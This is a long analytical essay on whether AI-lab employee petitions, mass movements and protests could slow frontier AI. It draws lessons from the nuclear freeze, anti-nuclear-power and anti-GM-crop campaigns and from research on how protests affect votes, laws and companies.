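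The argument for waiting also depends on how dangerous the work already is. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, said that after the summer's incidents it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier AI company. He thought that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to follow. thezvi did not go that far but was less sure than before the Hugging Face break-in.

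Others suspected an attempt to keep out competitors. Adam Thierer, a critic of technology regulation, called it outrageous that America's two leading AI companies wanted the government to promote limits for the whole sector. O'Callahan, who signed, answered in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that the signatories he knew were sincere. That seems likely, and it fits with the personal comments many signatories left. But sincere people can support a rule that also protects their employer. Whether this one would do so depends on details that nobody has settled, such as whether it would apply only to the largest developers or also to a small company trying to catch up.

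Critics also asked why China would wait while American companies held back. The signatories wanted an international effort but did not mention China. The AI Daily Brief argued that they knew no plan could work without China and should have said so.

### How Washington responded

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman had discussed tools for pacing AI with White House officials before the statement appeared, and that he wanted the government to hold them so that no single company would decide when to use them. By early December, however, the administration does not appear to have committed to the international effort the signatories requested.

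Its public comments were discouraging. After Amodei and other chief executives called for a slowdown in September, President Trump blamed "negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the executives to "go ahead" and slow down if their models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The next day, CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported Trump's view that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

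These men were answering the chief executives, and none of them directly addressed the July statement. Their replies still show the statement's main difficulty, which is that the companies want the government to coordinate a slowdown, while Johnson and Sacks want the companies to act themselves.

The statement was more useful to politicians who already wanted to restrain AI. In August Senator Bernie Sanders cited it in a letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He described the signatories as calling for "a pause button" and demanded that the companies press it. This went beyond what the signatories had written, but he could quote the companies' own chief scientists only because they had made their worries public.

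### When the chief executive signs too

One reader of thezvi's post argued that an open letter from employees works when it puts pressure on their managers, as the 2023 letter did on OpenAI's board. By that standard, "Pacing the Frontier" put very little pressure on Anthropic, because the company had publicly called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI seven weeks earlier and its chief executive signed the statement. It probably put little pressure on OpenAI either, since the company endorsed it and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language.

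The managers' support may have made the statement more persuasive in Washington, where officials would otherwise have wondered whether the companies agreed with their staff. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said such letters give them cover to act. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to make it widely known that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted them to start designing the arrangements before the government got involved.

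Executives who sign may find it harder to back away later. In September Amodei adopted the statement's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and promised outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, much like that of employees. In November he added an experimental waiting period. Lotz reported that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. These are concrete steps in the direction the signatories wanted. But Amodei had his own reasons for taking them, including the Hugging Face break-in, and nobody has shown that the signatures changed his mind.

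In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to any self-regulation by the industry and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Karpf's argument concerns Amodei's essay, but it also applies to a staff campaign that executives join, because they can support limits in general while keeping control of the ones that would require them to give something up now.

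Employees could have asked for something that required a bigger sacrifice from the company. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated in August that only about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working on how to keep self-improving AI under control. He thought managers would not move many more people to this work unless researchers pushed for it "with their voices and feet". A demand to move 200 researchers to it by a certain date would have tested OpenAI's managers in a way that the July statement did not. They could have granted it without Washington or China, but they would have had to delay other projects.

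### Why some demands won

The employees' success depended on more than the share of staff who signed. Roughly 5% of Google's workforce was enough to end the company's part in Project Maven, while a similar share of Anthropic and OpenAI staff taken together could not get a commitment from the US government. The Maven protesters and the OpenAI staff of 2023 both made demands that the people they addressed could grant immediately. Those people also had more to lose by refusing than by agreeing. Google risked losing researchers it valued over a small contract, and OpenAI's directors risked losing almost all of the company's staff.

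The 2026 campaign about military work asked managers to give up government business that a competitor could take, without saying what staff would do if managers refused. "Pacing the Frontier" addressed a government that did not employ its signatories and so had none of their labour to lose. The four famous cases suggest that employees have most power over specific decisions inside their own company, and much less over the race between companies. But four cases cannot prove a rule, and companies may have quietly met other demands.

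### Unions and lasting agreements

A union could win commitments that are harder to reverse than Google's weapons pledge, because an employer cannot change a signed contract on its own. Few AI researchers belong to a union. The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in 2021, accepts staff and contractors throughout Google's parent company but has no right to bargain for most of them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its pledge. No union is known to bargain for researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic.

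American law would also limit what a researchers' union could demand. Employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but they can generally refuse to bargain over which products to build. Supervisors have no legal right to unionise, which could exclude many senior researchers.

Protection from unfair dismissal is well within those limits. American union contracts commonly require an employer to show good cause for firing someone and let an independent arbitrator decide whether it has. Under such a contract, OpenAI would have had to show an arbitrator its evidence against the three safety researchers it fired in October 2026.

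## What did mass movements change in nuclear weapons, nuclear power and genetically modified crops?

Large public movements have opposed nuclear weapons since the 1950s, nuclear power since the 1970s and genetically modified (GM) crops since the 1990s. Most members did not work for the organisations building these technologies, so they could not withhold their labour. They could still vote, choose what to buy and block construction sites. Governments have restricted all three technologies, and one of the restrictions has probably caused thousands of deaths. Historians disagree about how far the movements were responsible for the restrictions.

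### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The blast was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died that September. Some 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb. In St Louis, researchers collected children's milk teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that the body stores like calcium. In 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists. On one day in November 1961, an estimated 50,000 American women demonstrated in about 60 cities.

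Protesters wanted nuclear tests to stop. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to end tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because the Americans and Soviets could not agree on how many inspections each would allow on its own soil.

President Eisenhower was willing to discuss arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as sharing civilian nuclear technology. According to *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018), protest at home and abroad made his administration realise that arms talks would have to give priority to ending nuclear tests. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little effect on the terms. Independently of the protests, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also gave the American and Soviet governments a strong reason to want an agreement.

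The 1963 test ban treaty ended most of the fallout, which benefited public health, but it did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more tests underground after the treaty than it had carried out in total before it. Protests still shrank, because the fallout that had been showing up in children's teeth was declining. A government can sometimes satisfy a movement by removing the harm people notice while continuing the program that caused it.

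### The freeze campaign

*Dr Strangelove Lives On* (Evangelista, 2026) recounts how veterans of the civil rights and anti-Vietnam War movements joined older "Ban the Bomb" activists and critics of nuclear power in the late 1970s to oppose a new round of the arms race. Peace groups were already asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons. In December 1979, Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told them that most Americans would agree if they asked both superpowers to stop together. In her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, she proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons.

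Voters could understand the freeze without comparing the merits of different missiles, and because it applied to both sides, it did not sound like surrender. Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace groups first, then churches, unions and other large organisations, then middle America, and only then to bring the freeze into elections. Peace groups had offered the campaign space on the East Coast, but it put its headquarters in St Louis.

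Support for a nuclear freeze grew quickly, according to Lawrence Wittner, the historian who has done most to establish the case for the movement. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that in 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze and petitions gathered more than 2.3 million signatures. It puts the 12 June rally in New York at nearly a million people, while Weigel's *A Long March* gives a range of 500,000 to a million. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and dozens of cities and counties, covering about a third of the American electorate, and it won in nine of the states. Support averaged 72% in polls in 1983.

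Congress was less decisive. In May 1983, the House of Representatives voted 278 to 149 for a freeze resolution. The resolution was non-binding, and President Reagan's supporters had amended it so that a freeze would lapse if arms reductions did not follow within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* noted that supporters and opponents both claimed victory. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected a similar measure.

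The House's support for the freeze did not stop it from funding new weapons. In December 1982 it voted 245 to 176 to delete $988 million for the MX, a new long-range missile, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 751* (1982). Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called that month's congressional votes the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history, but acknowledged that they only delayed the money. Less than three weeks after passing the freeze resolution, the newly elected House released funds for the MX by 239 to 186, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123* (1983). Some members must have voted for both the resolution and the missile funds. They could please the movement with a resolution that did not affect funding and still avoid looking weak on defence.

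### Who deserves the credit for the arms treaties?

The superpowers never adopted the freeze. Reagan won re-election in 1984 and the movement faded. Yet in 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. In 1991 their countries also agreed to cut long-range weapons.

Wittner thinks the protesters brought this about. Reagan's former officials told him in interviews how much the campaign had worried them. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, ran a group of officials from several agencies and ordered each of them to make at least four public appearances against the freeze within thirty days. Reagan accused foreign agents of helping to start the movement, a claim the FBI did not support. He also began to say, in April 1982, shortly after two senators announced a freeze resolution, that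 "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

The Reagan administration's policy also changed. In Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, officials say they needed serious arms talks to get Congress to fund weapons. Congress eventually funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles Reagan wanted. In Europe, where huge crowds were protesting against new American missiles, allied governments begged Washington for real negotiations. Reagan's "zero option", an offer to cancel those missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, became the basis of the INF Treaty. An American official joked to a European campaigner that the idea had come from the protesters' banners. Some other officials had backed the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse it.

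Other historians credit Reagan's military build-up, which they think convinced Soviet leaders that they could not compete. William Inboden argues that Reagan deliberately combined pressure with conciliation and drove the Soviet Union to a "negotiated surrender", though reviewers in Passport (2023) disagreed about whether Reagan was so indispensable. One test of the two views is Reagan's January 1984 speech, in which he told the Soviet Union that the two countries shared an interest in avoiding war. Wittner presents it as a response to the protests, but the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* argues that Reagan had worked out most of its content years earlier and was waiting until America was strong enough to negotiate.

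The historian Melvyn Leffler gives most of the credit to Gorbachev. In *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), he quotes Gorbachev's closest aide, who thought American armaments had perhaps played no role in Soviet decisions. Leffler concedes that other Soviet officials said the opposite. In his account, Reagan mattered because he sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and Gorbachev came to trust him.

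Knopf, who took part in the freeze movement as a student, gives the protesters a smaller but important part. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), he used statistical analysis to show that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek talks on long-range weapons. Reagan's officials had meant to finish modernising their arsenal before negotiating, but the freeze campaign made them start talks sooner. In *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?* (2004), Knopf adds that Washington's softer tone mattered because Soviet intelligence had feared an American surprise attack, to the point of a war scare in late 1983. A reformer like Gorbachev would have found it harder to win support if Washington had still seemed bent on destroying the Soviet Union.

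The timing fits Knopf's view best. Reagan's language and negotiating plans changed in 1982 and 1983, when the movement was at its height. The treaties came years later, after the movement had faded, and only after Gorbachev, the fourth Soviet leader of Reagan's presidency, had taken power. Protest can explain why the United States was already negotiating, but not why the Soviet Union made such large concessions. Wittner overstates the change when he writes that the two countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s, since the US Navy was still receiving new Trident missiles. The freeze campaigners were also lucky that Reagan privately hated nuclear weapons. The same pressure might have achieved much less with a president who did not.

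Critics also object that disarmament campaigns may weaken one side more than the other. NIPP (2025), an American institute that studies nuclear strategy, points out that such campaigns are much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. No Soviet citizen could have organised a referendum on the freeze. But Western activists and scientists did reach Soviet officials directly. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, concludes that they sometimes played a crucial role by supplying information and ideas to a closed society. Gorbachev said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations, and he separated the INF talks from the dispute over missile defence partly on activists' advice. The activists had this influence because Gorbachev, an unusual leader, was willing to listen.

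### Nuclear power in four countries

In the 1970s, similar movements in many rich countries tried to stop the construction of nuclear power stations, with very different results. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared four of these movements in a 1986 article and argued that political systems explained much of the difference. He asked how easily new demands could enter politics through parties, parliament and access to officials, and how well the state could carry out its policies. The table applies his two questions and adds what happened later.

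| Country | Open to new demands? | Able to carry out its plans? | What opponents mostly did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Worked through parties and a 1980 referendum | Parliament voted to close all reactors by 2010, then changed course; six still run |
| United States | Yes | No | Used hearings, lawsuits and local votes | Long delays; utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders |
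| France | No | Yes | Marched and occupied sites | The state kept building; reactors supply about two-thirds of electricity |
| West Germany | No | No | Occupied sites and went to court | Years of stalemate, then a Green party and a complete phase-out |

The size of a protest was not enough on its own to stop a reactor. In France, around 60,000 people marched on the site of the Superphénix reactor in July 1977. Police fought them, one protester died, and the reactor opened anyway. In West Germany, about 28,000 people had occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975. Local courts then delayed the project for years, and the state government eventually gave it up. French opponents had no court or regional government that could delay or cancel a reactor.

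Kitschelt's explanation leaves out some of the economics. American utilities also cancelled reactors because interest rates had risen and electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 would have brought stricter rules even without a movement. France had little oil or coal of its own, which gave its government an unusually strong reason to persist with nuclear power.

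Kitschelt's scheme also did not predict which country would close its reactors. In 1986 the movement seemed to have succeeded in Sweden and reached a stalemate in West Germany. But Kitschelt had noticed that people shut out of a closed political system may try to change the system itself, and German activists did, helping to found the Green Party in 1980. The Greens entered the national government in 1998 and negotiated a nuclear phase-out with the utilities. Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed her decision within days of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, as huge crowds demonstrated in German cities. Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023.

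Germany abandoned nuclear power after Fukushima, but France, Britain and the United States did not, so the accident alone cannot explain Germany's decision. The difference was that Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement, a Green party that grew out of it, and a state election two weeks after the accident that the Greens were about to win.

### What Germany's phase-out cost

After Germany closed reactors in response to Fukushima, coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power, according to the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha. They used hourly data from power plants to estimate how the German system would have run if those reactors had stayed open. In a 2019 working paper, they put the cost of the closures at about $12 billion a year, most of it from roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year caused by air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they lowered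 this to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. On either estimate, the cost was far greater than the benefit of avoiding nuclear accidents and waste.

These deaths are statistical estimates, so nobody can name the victims, and the total depends on how researchers think small amounts of soot affect health. Supporters of the phase-out also object that the comparison takes the growth of wind and solar power as given, although the same Green politicians passed the law in 2000 that subsidised it and helped to make solar panels cheap around the world. That is a fair point, but it does not justify closing reactors before coal plants, because Germany could have subsidised solar panels and kept its reactors running.

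The campaigners wanted to protect people from nuclear power, which they thought was dangerous. They succeeded, but the country burned more coal as a result, and coal kills many more people than nuclear power for each unit of electricity.

### How GM food left European shelves

GM food first reached British shoppers in 1996 as a tomato purée. Two supermarkets labelled it clearly and sold it for less than ordinary purée, and it sold well. Later that year, American soya shipments arrived in Europe with GM and ordinary beans mixed, so shoppers could no longer choose between them. This was terrible timing for the industry, because people had little trust in official assurances about food. In March, after years of saying that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably passed to people through it.

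Environmental and consumer groups wanted labels and a halt to new approvals, and many wanted no GM crops at all. In Austria, 1.2 million people, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM crops in 1997. Elsewhere, activists pulled up trial crops. Campaigners could also put pressure on supermarkets, which did not require mass protests. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, much of it under their own brands, and they competed fiercely for trust. After Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, rival chains had to explain why they had not. By the end of 1999, the other large chains and several big food manufacturers had followed. The sociologist Rachel Schurman, who studied the campaign, argued in 2004 that this industry structure was a major reason for its success.

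Supermarkets gave up almost nothing by switching away from GM soya. It saved farmers money and effort, but it did not make biscuits taste better or cost noticeably less, so few customers missed it. The seed company Monsanto could not pressure the shops because it sold to farmers.

Governments acted at the same time. The European Union approved no new GM crops after October 1998, and in June 1999 five member states declared that they would block approvals until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place. The halt lasted until 2004. A World Trade Organization panel later ruled that it had caused undue delay, but by then the market had disappeared. Farmers in the EU now grow only one GM crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. But the victory was far from complete, because European livestock eat millions of tonnes of imported GM soya each year, and meat from these animals does not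 have to be labelled. The use of GM crops therefore continued out of public view, as nuclear testing did when it moved underground.

The movement can claim more of the credit here than the freeze campaigners, because the companies changed course within months and said they were responding to customers. It is harder to show that the movement prevented any harm. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that GM foods were more dangerous to eat than other foods. British field trials reported in 2003 found fewer weeds and insects in fields of GM beet and oilseed rape, because farmers could spray those crops with stronger weedkillers. The halt therefore probably spared some farmland wildlife.

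The harms are easier to find but also uncertain. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had raised yields by an average of 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%, with larger gains in poor countries. Emma Kovak and colleagues estimated in 2022 that if Europe grew GM crops as widely as the United States does, it could avoid greenhouse gas emissions equal to 7.5% of those from its farms. Some of the harm may have fallen on people who took no part in the debate. During a food crisis in 2002, Zambia refused American GM maize, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe. Critics blame campaigners for the long delay of Golden Rice, which scientists modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency in children, though its developers also had trouble breeding varieties that grew well.

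### Is the freeze a good model for AI?

Campaigners against AI have borrowed the nuclear freeze's name. In October 2026, protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters demanded that companies "Freeze AI Now", according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). A month earlier, the journalist Garrison Lovely had argued for the comparison in *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026), published in his newsletter, Obsolete. He praises the freeze for making a simple, ambitious demand of both sides, opening a debate that technical experts had dominated, and bringing together pacifists and retired admirals. He writes that the way it changed Reagan's position helped persuade him that stopping AI is "ambitious, but eminently achievable".

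Conservatives remember the nuclear freeze movement more critically. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, calls supporters of an AI freeze the technology's most dogmatic opponents and repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the nuclear freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Krauthammer accepted that the nuclear freeze's supporters had good reason to worry. Partisan Review (1986) quotes his objection that a freeze sought real reductions but would remove "any leverage we might have to bring them about".

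The INF Treaty partly supports Krauthammer's argument. The United States traded away missiles that it had put in Europe from late 1983, and an early freeze would have kept them out and left the Soviet ones in place. But his argument is weaker for AI. A government can dismantle a missile in exchange for a concession, but if it builds a more capable model to bargain with, it cannot make its researchers forget how they did it. Lovely is also somewhat too optimistic. The freeze campaign helped bring about talks, a change of tone and possibly treaties, but it never got a freeze, and both countries went on building weapons even when the campaign was at its strongest. If AI follows the same course, campaigners might get a summit years before a halt.

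| | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power | GM crops in Europe | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people could see | Fallout, missiles, films of explosions | A reactor near home | Little, until labels appeared | Chatbots and data centres, but not training |
| Main builders | Two governments held over nine-tenths of warheads | Utilities and a few reactor makers | A few seed companies | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
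| Checking a halt | Easy for large explosions, hard for warhead production | Easy | A cheap genetic test | Large data centres are easy to find, but their use is hard to check |
| Owners | Governments | Utilities, many of them state-owned | Companies and farmers | Companies and their investors |
| Everyday use | None | Electricity, which other sources also supply | Few benefits that shoppers noticed | Help with work, study and much else |

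Campaigners benefit from AI having few builders, as nuclear weapons did in the Cold War, because an agreement needs few signatures. Verification is a more serious obstacle. In 1963, negotiators banned only the nuclear tests they could easily detect. An AI agreement might likewise cover very large training runs but miss research on getting more capability from the same chips.

Private ownership of AI changes whom a movement has to persuade. Reagan could order his own negotiators to make an offer, but a president who wanted to stop AI development would need a law or an emergency power, and would face companies with lawyers, lobbyists and shareholders. Private ownership also lets campaigners press companies through their customers, as they did with GM food. For this to work on AI, those customers must be able to drop it without losing much, as supermarkets could with GM food. An employer that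 relies on AI to write software would lose a lot. The cheap tomato purée sold well until the campaign took off, which suggests that usefulness does not protect a product completely, but the purée saved shoppers only pennies.

Data centres are the closest thing AI has to a local nuclear reactor. *Strange Stability* (2026) lists public opposition to dangerous, polluting facilities near people's homes among the parallels between the nuclear age and the AI debate. Neighbours who object to the noise or to higher electricity bills can slow construction, as German villagers did at Wyhl. They may also stop protesting once a company pays for its own power or builds elsewhere, as many parents did when nuclear tests moved underground. A movement that recruits people over electricity bills therefore also has to persuade them to care about what the computers are doing.

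Some specialists reject the nuclear comparison. *Today's AI Threat*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. In 1982, people had seen photographs of Hiroshima and agreed on what a nuclear war would do, so they argued only about how to prevent one. The experts who most fear an AI catastrophe have no comparable event to point to, and their colleagues dispute whether such a catastrophe is possible.

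In Germany, coal plants took over from reactors, so both Lovely's side and Rothman's have to consider what would replace any AI work that stops. A freeze covering every leading developer would delay useful medicines along with the dangers. One covering only American companies might leave the work to less careful developers. Forsberg's insistence that both superpowers stop together was good politics in 1980, and for AI it is also the part of her proposal that most affects whether a freeze would make anyone safer.

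## When does protest change votes, laws or company conduct?

Protests tend to happen when opinion is already moving, which makes their effect hard to isolate. The nuclear freeze campaign held its largest rally in 1982, when support for a freeze was already widespread, so a politician who changed position that summer may have been responding to the polls rather than the march. Comparing places that had large protests with places that had small ones doesn't solve this problem, because public anger probably affects both the size of a town's protest and how the town votes. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which a chance event unrelated to local opinion makes one protest larger than another.

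### Rain on the Tea Party

The Tea Party was a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its first large national rallies, some of which took place in the rain.

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that had less. It adjusted for how often each county usually gets rain in April, since places with wet springs may also vote differently, and for income, race and earlier election results. After these adjustments, whether a county got rain that Wednesday should have been close to random.

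Rain roughly halved attendance. On average 0.16% of a county's population turned out, and rain reduced that share by 0.082 percentage points. In the congressional elections of November 2010, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher in dry counties than in wet ones, while Democratic votes barely differed. If rain changed votes only by keeping people away from rallies, dividing the difference in votes by the difference in attendance gives the effect of one more protester:

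**1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 12.7 extra Republican votes per extra protester**

A rally can start a local group that keeps recruiting for months, while one protester can hardly talk a dozen people into voting. Counties with dry weather on the day of the rallies had about 13% more Tea Party organisers and larger rallies the following year. Members of Congress from dry districts also cast about one more conservative vote out of the 24 that a conservative group scored in 2010. This difference persisted, whereas it should have shrunk over time if politicians had only used the crowds to gauge public opinion and later got better information.

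The calculation fails if rain affected votes other than by reducing attendance. A wet rally is less enjoyable for those who attend, and local newspapers in places where it had rained ran 20–25% fewer articles about the Tea Party that week. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to the weather. He calculated that plausible side effects of this kind are often large enough to overturn published results.

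The statistician Andrew Gelman raised another objection in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017). Neighbouring counties tend to get rain at the same time, so the study's 2,758 counties amount to far fewer independent cases. Gelman thought it was "more of an N=5 or N=10 thing". Madestam and colleagues had checked for flukes by pretending that the rallies took place on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none of those dates produced a combined effect as large. This check answers Gelman fairly well, because the rain on those other dates was clustered too, but it does not answer Mellon's objection.

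Gelman still found the conclusion believable, since organisers have long said that protests energise their own side. But the Tea Party also had a major party willing to nominate its supporters. A movement without such a party could hold equally large rallies and have less effect on elections.

### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) studies Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Democratic presidential candidates' vote share was 1.6–2.5% higher in counties near nonviolent protests. Peaceful protest was especially effective when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers, because newspapers then wrote about civil rights. When protesters started the violence, newspapers focused on crime and social control. Wasow estimates that violent protests in 1968 moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, which may have been enough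 to elect Richard Nixon.

That range is wide, and the 1968 estimate also relies on rain, which kept some people off the streets in the weeks after Martin Luther King's murder, so Mellon's objection applies here too. The political scientist Ryan Enos told Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial politics had changed a great deal since then and that the destruction in the 1960s was far greater than in recent unrest. Enos and two colleagues had found a different result in Los Angeles, where local voters became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 riot. A riot may win sympathy among people who share the rioters' grievance and frighten those who watch it on television, so its net effect depends on which group decides the election.

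### The 3.5% rule

Activists often repeat the claim that a movement wins once 3.5% of the population takes part. The claim comes from research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no government in the data had survived a campaign in which at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. In the United States today, that would be about 12 million people.

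Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the 3.5% figure a description of past movements rather than a recipe. Most successful campaigns never reached it, and a movement that began in Bahrain in 2011 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part. Crowds of that size usually have much wider support behind them, as Chenoweth explains in a passage quoted by the Commons Library. A movement that turned out as many people without that wider support should not expect the same results. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* estimates that governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010.

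The rule has little bearing on technology policy because these campaigns were trying to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. A dictator falls when soldiers and officials stop obeying orders, and a huge crowd makes that more likely because it includes their friends and relatives. A law on AI testing needs a majority in a legislature. Winning that majority might take far fewer than 12 million protesters, or might be impossible even with more.

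Research on ordinary legislation is a better guide. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) cites work that followed the American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements over time. That work found that protest rarely changed policy unless public opinion was already favourable and the movement had allies in office.

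### Share prices, boycotts and new shops

Protest may influence companies through their investors. In a 2007 paper, the sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule examined 342 protests against listed American companies that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. From 20 days before a protest to five days after it, the company's shares did about 1% worse on average than King and Soule predicted from the market's movements and the shares' previous months of trading.

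Some of those protests coincided with other news, such as layoffs or a takeover. Excluding them, the average shortfall was only 0.4%, or almost 1% if the same data are averaged differently. The subject of the protest mattered more. Shares did about 4 percentage points worse after protests over labour issues than after otherwise similar protests, and between 5 and 6 points worse after protests over consumer issues. Neither the number of protesters nor a call for a boycott made a clear difference. Longer newspaper articles were associated with larger falls, but companies that had already been in the news a lot lost less.

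If investors still react this way, a march about human extinction should not worry an AI company's shareholders much. The march isn't about the company's staff or the quality of its product, and these companies are already in the news every day. A protest by parents whose children a chatbot has harmed would be more like the consumer protests that hurt share prices.

Much of the damage from boycotts seems to be to a company's reputation, although King (2011) sets out a theory in which they work by disrupting its resources and routines. King studied boycotts between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies were more likely to give in when the press covered the boycott heavily and when their reputation had already been declining.

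Protest has a less predictable effect on sales. When the head of Goya Foods praised President Trump in 2020, opponents called for a boycott and supporters bought more of its products. The marketing researchers Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales rose by about 22% but returned to normal within three weeks. When conservatives boycotted Bud Light in 2023 over a promotion with a transgender influencer, the same researchers found that sales were about 28% lower over the first three months. Bud Light drinkers could easily switch to a nearly identical beer. Many chatbot users could switch just as easily, so a boycott is a threat to any one AI company. But a boycott, like a researcher's move to a rival company, would do little to slow the AI race.

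Protest can also change a company's plans before it has invested much. Paul Ingram, Lori Yue and Hayagreeva Rao studied about 1,600 proposals for new Walmart shops between 1998 and 2005. Protesters opposed 563 of them, and Walmart abandoned roughly two-thirds of those. The researchers concluded that Walmart used cheap proposals to find out where people would object, and was more willing to press on where it expected a shop to be especially profitable. They later extended the work to its rival Target, on the theory that companies watch protests against their competitors to learn what to expect (Social Science Space's *Prolonged Pickets* (2013) describes the design). Walmart could usually build somewhere else, so protesters kept it out of their town without necessarily reducing the number of shops it opened, and the same may be true of protests against data centres.

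### Do extremists help or hurt the moderates?

Most movements have an extreme wing, or radical flank. It might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison or discredit everyone who shares the cause.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In one, participants first read about an animal rights group. The researchers randomly varied whether the group wanted to improve farms or end all use of animals, and whether it held peaceful marches or blocked roads and threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks. Everyone then read the same description of another, moderate group.

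Extreme tactics hurt the group that used them but helped the moderates. In the other experiment, which concerned climate groups, support for the moderate group averaged 73 out of 100 among people who had read about extreme tactics and 69 among people who had not. Reading about extreme tactics also made people slightly more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events. An extreme goal, by contrast, did not significantly change support for the moderates in the animal rights experiment. Participants apparently judged the moderates by comparing the two groups' tactics rather than their goals.

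These effects are small, about a seventh of the usual spread in people's answers. The study's design also made them easier to detect, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, because participants read about one group immediately after the other. Someone who sees news of a blocked road and a petition months apart may not compare the two groups.

A study of a real protest had a similar result. In November 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, London's orbital motorway. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that was not involved. In Big Issue, members of the research team present this as a case of the radical flank effect. However, exposure to news of the protest was not random, so people who were becoming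 more interested in the environment may simply have noticed both groups. Berglund and colleagues describe the support from such surveys as very small. Simpson worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

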